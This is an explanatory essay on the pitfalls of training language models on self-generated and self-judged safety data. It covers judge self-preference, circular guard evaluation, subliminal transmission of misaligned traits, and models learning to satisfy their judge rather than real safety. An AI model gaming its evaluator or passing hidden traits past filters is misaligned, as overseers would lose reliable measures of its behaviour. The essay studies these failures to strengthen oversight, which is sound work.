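On programming problems, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges and reached 20 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, so its ratio reflects a small number of mistakes concentrated on its own code. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

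A shared blind spot would explain the programming result, since a model that misunderstands a problem writes faulty code and then checks it with the same misunderstanding. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports this explanation. Much of the self-preference it measures is justified because stronger models write better answers. Unjustified self-preference persists mainly where the judge is bad at the task. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it in those cases, but Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on simple instructions.

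Some of what researchers call self-preference may be ordinary judging errors. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) covers 37,448 comparisons and found that only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded a control baseline. The wrong response enters the training data either way, so the distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Switching to a different judge removes favouritism, but ordinary errors will remain unless the new judge is also more accurate.

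Developers can't correct for self-bias with a fixed adjustment, because some models overrate their own answers and others underrate them. *UDA* (2025) reports self-bias ranging from −38% to +90% on one set of prompts.

In self-distillation, the candidate responses usually all come from one model, so a general preference for its own text doesn't favour any of them. It can still make a pass-or-fail filter too lenient. A judge may also favour the candidate closest to its usual way of writing, since earlier research cited by Ansari and colleagues found that judges prefer text that is predictable to them. That would be a bad way to choose safety data, because in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments the unsafe responses were the closest to the model's earlier behaviour.

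### When the filter is also the examiner

A separate guard model avoids self-preference, but the supervision is still circular if the same guard both selects the training data and scores the result. ThinkSafe uses Llama-Guard-3 for both when checking for harmful responses, and WildGuard to measure over-refusal.

Suppose 40% of a model's responses are harmful and the guard recognises three-quarters of them, so the reported rate is 30%. Training removes nearly all the harm the guard recognises and none that it misses. The reported rate might then fall to 2% while the true rate falls only to 12%. The model would be safer, but it would still produce harmful responses six times as often as reported.

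Similarly, a model that perfectly matched ThinkSafe's theoretical target would score zero for harmfulness on the training prompts, no matter what the guard had missed.

Other results from Lee and colleagues suggest that the inflation is modest. The guard rejected very few of Qwen3-8B's steered refusals, so it had little effect on that model's data. Filtering without steering also did not improve the model's score. Reinforcement learning should have benefited most from the inflation, because its reward was a guard's score, but it did worse than ThinkSafe on safety.

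These results don't measure how much harm Llama-Guard-3 misses in the finished models. The later papers that reran ThinkSafe also used Llama Guard to judge harm, so they don't measure it either. An unrelated judge might produce different results, as the outside evaluators did for Qihoo 360's bilingual model. It could score the responses from before and after training, which would take 626 judgments per model for StrongReject's 313 prompts. If harmful responses fell by a similar proportion under both judges, the shared guard would be a minor concern.

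### Training on the results of earlier training

Repeating the process can let errors build up. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024), a paper from Meta, popularised the idea. Its Llama 2 model wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them itself, and DPO then trained it to prefer the best to the worst. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its responses also more than doubled in length. Model judges tend to reward length (in the medical experiment, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better), so quality probably improved less than the win rate suggests.

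*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports both improvement and decline. A small Llama model answered 100 school mathematics problems repeatedly, each time reading some of its earlier answers to the other problems. Averaged over 100 runs, its accuracy was 24.9% at the start and 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Picking the highest of 40 noisy scores exaggerates the peak, but a developer without the correct answers couldn't have known when to stop.

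The researchers had to draw half of each round's answers from the model's original context. Without this, the process sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of consistent but poor answers.

A second experiment shows how such a process can lose variety. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. After 2,048 rounds, it answered the scientific questions in the emotional style too. It described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the set-up where this effect was clearest.

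Neither experiment changed the model's weights, but a 2026 course project by two Stanford students did, using the simplest form of self-distillation. The students first made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. They then trained it on its own unfiltered responses for ten rounds, with no judge and no special instruction.

Misaligned responses fell from 10.2% to 5.8% when the model was mildly misaligned at the start, but rose from 15.2% to 19.0% when it was severely misaligned. Each figure comes from one training run and 400 responses scored by GPT-4o, so the rise could be chance.

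The students' explanation is still useful. Training a model on its own unselected responses normally teaches it nothing on average, but here the sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens, and training made those tokens even rarer. To test this, the students measured how likely the model was to name particular people first when asked to choose historical dinner guests. In the mild version, dictators' names had a combined probability of 0.23%, compared with 35.5% for a list of harmless names. In the severe version, the figures were 1.58% and 12.2%. Sampling could therefore discard most of the dictators' names in the mild version but not in the severe one. Without an outside signal, the process strengthens whatever is already common, good or bad.

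### Self-MOA: a loop with outside judges

A loop can use a judge other than the model itself. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) built such a loop, called Self-MOA, for four assistants with one to two billion parameters. They first removed the assistants' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, to see what the loop could achieve by itself.

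Each round begins with up to 1,000 harmful prompts. One helper model expands them and another disguises their purpose. The assistant then writes several responses to each prompt, which Llama-Guard-3 scores for safety and a second model scores for helpfulness. Once the scores have yielded 1,000 preference pairs, the assistant trains on them with a variant of DPO. The helper models train on successful attacks, so the prompts target the assistant's current weaknesses. The assistants went through five to eight stages of this training.

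Different models scored the final results. Safety on a group of attack datasets improved by 41.2% on average over the stripped assistants, while helpfulness on harmless prompts fell by 4.1%. Saha and colleagues also trained the same assistants on about 70,000 preference pairs with human supervision. Self-MOA used between an eleventh and a sixth as much data, and its assistants scored 17.1% better for safety than the human-supervised ones on the attack datasets and 12.3% better on a larger benchmark.

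Human raters also preferred Self-MOA, but their ratings showed a safety advantage of only 7.94%. They used a five-point scale and the automatic judge used a different one, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the improvement also appears when new judges and people score the responses, which is better evidence than a score from the training filter would be. Saha and colleagues describe the gains as robustness under "evaluator-defined safety" and warn that results may differ for models that start with their safety training intact.

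The loop probably kept working because its judges stayed fixed and it kept receiving new attacks. Eight stages are too few to show that it would continue to improve.

### Traits that no filter can see

All the checks so far look for something wrong in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through text that contains no sign of it. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

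The same thing happened with harmful traits. A student trained on numbers written by a misaligned model gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student started from different models.

A short calculation shows why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J_x$ describe how the output for text $x$ changes with the weights. If the student takes a small step of size $\varepsilon$ to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its weights change by $\varepsilon\sum_x J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta$. The overlap between this change and $\Delta$ is

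$$\varepsilon\sum_x\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The overlap is never negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or gets no further from it, whatever the text is about. The argument fails for two models with different starting weights, because the $\Delta$ between them is not small.

Self-distillation always satisfies the condition, because teacher and student begin as the same model. In the first round, the only traits the teacher has that the student lacks are those caused by its extra instruction. For example, an instruction to refuse might make the teacher more suspicious in general, and the student could pick this up from responses that look normal. In later rounds the teacher has itself changed, so it could pass on more traits. Cloud and colleagues planted strong traits on purpose, so their results don't show how much an ordinary refusal instruction would transmit.

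More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### What consistency can recover

A model may miss a mistake in one response and still detect that several responses are inconsistent with each other. So a model that misjudges a response may still have better information to offer, contrary to what the objection assumes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* builds a theory on this idea that covers ICM and several related methods.

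One experiment makes the case well. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and also solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, which is far too weak to follow the mathematics. Taken one at a time, it found the deceptive solutions more probable than the honest ones. The researchers then gave it groups of about five solutions to related problems and calculated

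$$\log p(a_1,\dots,a_k)-\sum_i\log p(a_i),$$

which measures how much more probable the solutions become when the judge reads them together. By this measure the honest solutions scored higher. A wrong solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, and these are often the statements that related solutions rely on. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so mistakes that a model makes sincerely may be harder to detect.

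The theory defines the coherence $\chi$ of a full set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. Suppose $N$ of the questions, chosen at random, have known correct answers. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, accuracy on all the questions differs from accuracy on those $N$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

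More coherent answers have a $\chi$ closer to zero, which makes the bound tighter. With 1,000 known answers and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 23 percentage points if $\chi=-50$ and 45 if $\chi=-200$.

The main theorem is about which model's probabilities a developer should use when looking for answers that are coherent and match the known ones. The guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those of the process that generates correct answers. A pretrained model is the natural choice because it has been trained on more data than any other available source.

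The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities don't depend on the order in which it reads the examples, which is only roughly true of language models. It also takes $\delta$ to be extremely small, so it describes worst-case outcomes, not typical ones. The researchers acknowledge that a better worst-case guarantee doesn't prove that coherence beats other methods in practice, and they ran no direct comparison.

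The most important assumption for self-made safety labels is that some correct answers are known. When $N$ is zero, the bound is infinite. The researchers reply that pretraining has already provided the supervision, so a search for coherence draws on human knowledge and isn't really circular. That is a good reply for arithmetic or common misconceptions, where most of the relevant text supports the same answer. But their claim that pretraining can replace the known answers is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument.

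### Why a consistent error survives

The researchers say the true answers, as a set, only have to be more coherent than a typical set drawn from the model. Not every true answer has to be the model's most likely answer. If the true set isn't more coherent, the search may settle on answers that are coherent and false.

The example below uses four prompts about a chemical whose dangerous use appears in very little of the model's pretraining text. The probabilities are invented.

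| Labels for the four prompts | Probability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| All benign | 0.60 | −0.74 |
| All harmful | 0.10 | −3.32 |
| One of the 14 mixed sets | 0.30 in total | −5.54 each |

A set of labels drawn at random from these probabilities has an average coherence of −2.44. If the chemical is harmless, the correct set scores −0.74 and the condition holds. Labels drawn at random would be right 75% of the time, and the search raises this to 100%. If all four prompts are harmful, the correct set scores −3.32 and the condition fails. Random labels would then be right 25% of the time, and the search lowers this to zero.

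The search removes scattered errors in the first case and scattered correct labels in the second, where those labels were the only sign that something might be wrong. A developer would have to know the right answers already to tell which case applies.

The researchers point out that societies have usually recognised a false but consistent ideology when it clashed with new observations. This supports their trust in coherence, but it also suggests that a source of new information is needed. They also warn that even a small difference between what developers want and what the model's probabilities reward can have an arbitrarily large effect on alignment.

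### Checks from outside the circle

The most direct remedy is to use a judge from another model family. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. The quality of the judges mattered more than their variety, as expected if incompetence causes much of the problem. Another model from the starting model's family is a poor choice, because the researchers found similar bias within families. Models from different companies can also share training data, so a unanimous panel may still be wrong.

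A small human audit can find errors that every model shares, provided people read responses that the judge has passed. In the example at the start, where the judge passed all 100 wrong responses, a person who read 30 of the 1,000 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Showing that errors are rare requires a larger sample. If a person finds no errors in $n$ randomly chosen responses, the true error rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), so finding none in 300 suggests a rate below about 1%. The person also has to be able to recognise the errors, so the chemical example would need a chemist.

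Held-out rules can test whether the model has learned more than its judge checks. A developer with 20 safety rules could use 15 to write and filter the training data and keep the other five for the final evaluation, with test prompts written by people. If behaviour improves under the 15 rules but not the other five, the model has probably learned to satisfy its judge. The five should follow from the same general idea of harm as the 15, because a model can't infer an arbitrary rule, such as a particular country's ban on election polls before a vote. The developer has to show the model a rule like that, and can hold back test cases instead.

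The audit should also cover the trained model's responses, including those to prompts unrelated to safety. A trait like the preference for owls cannot be detected in the training data and appears only in the model's behavior.
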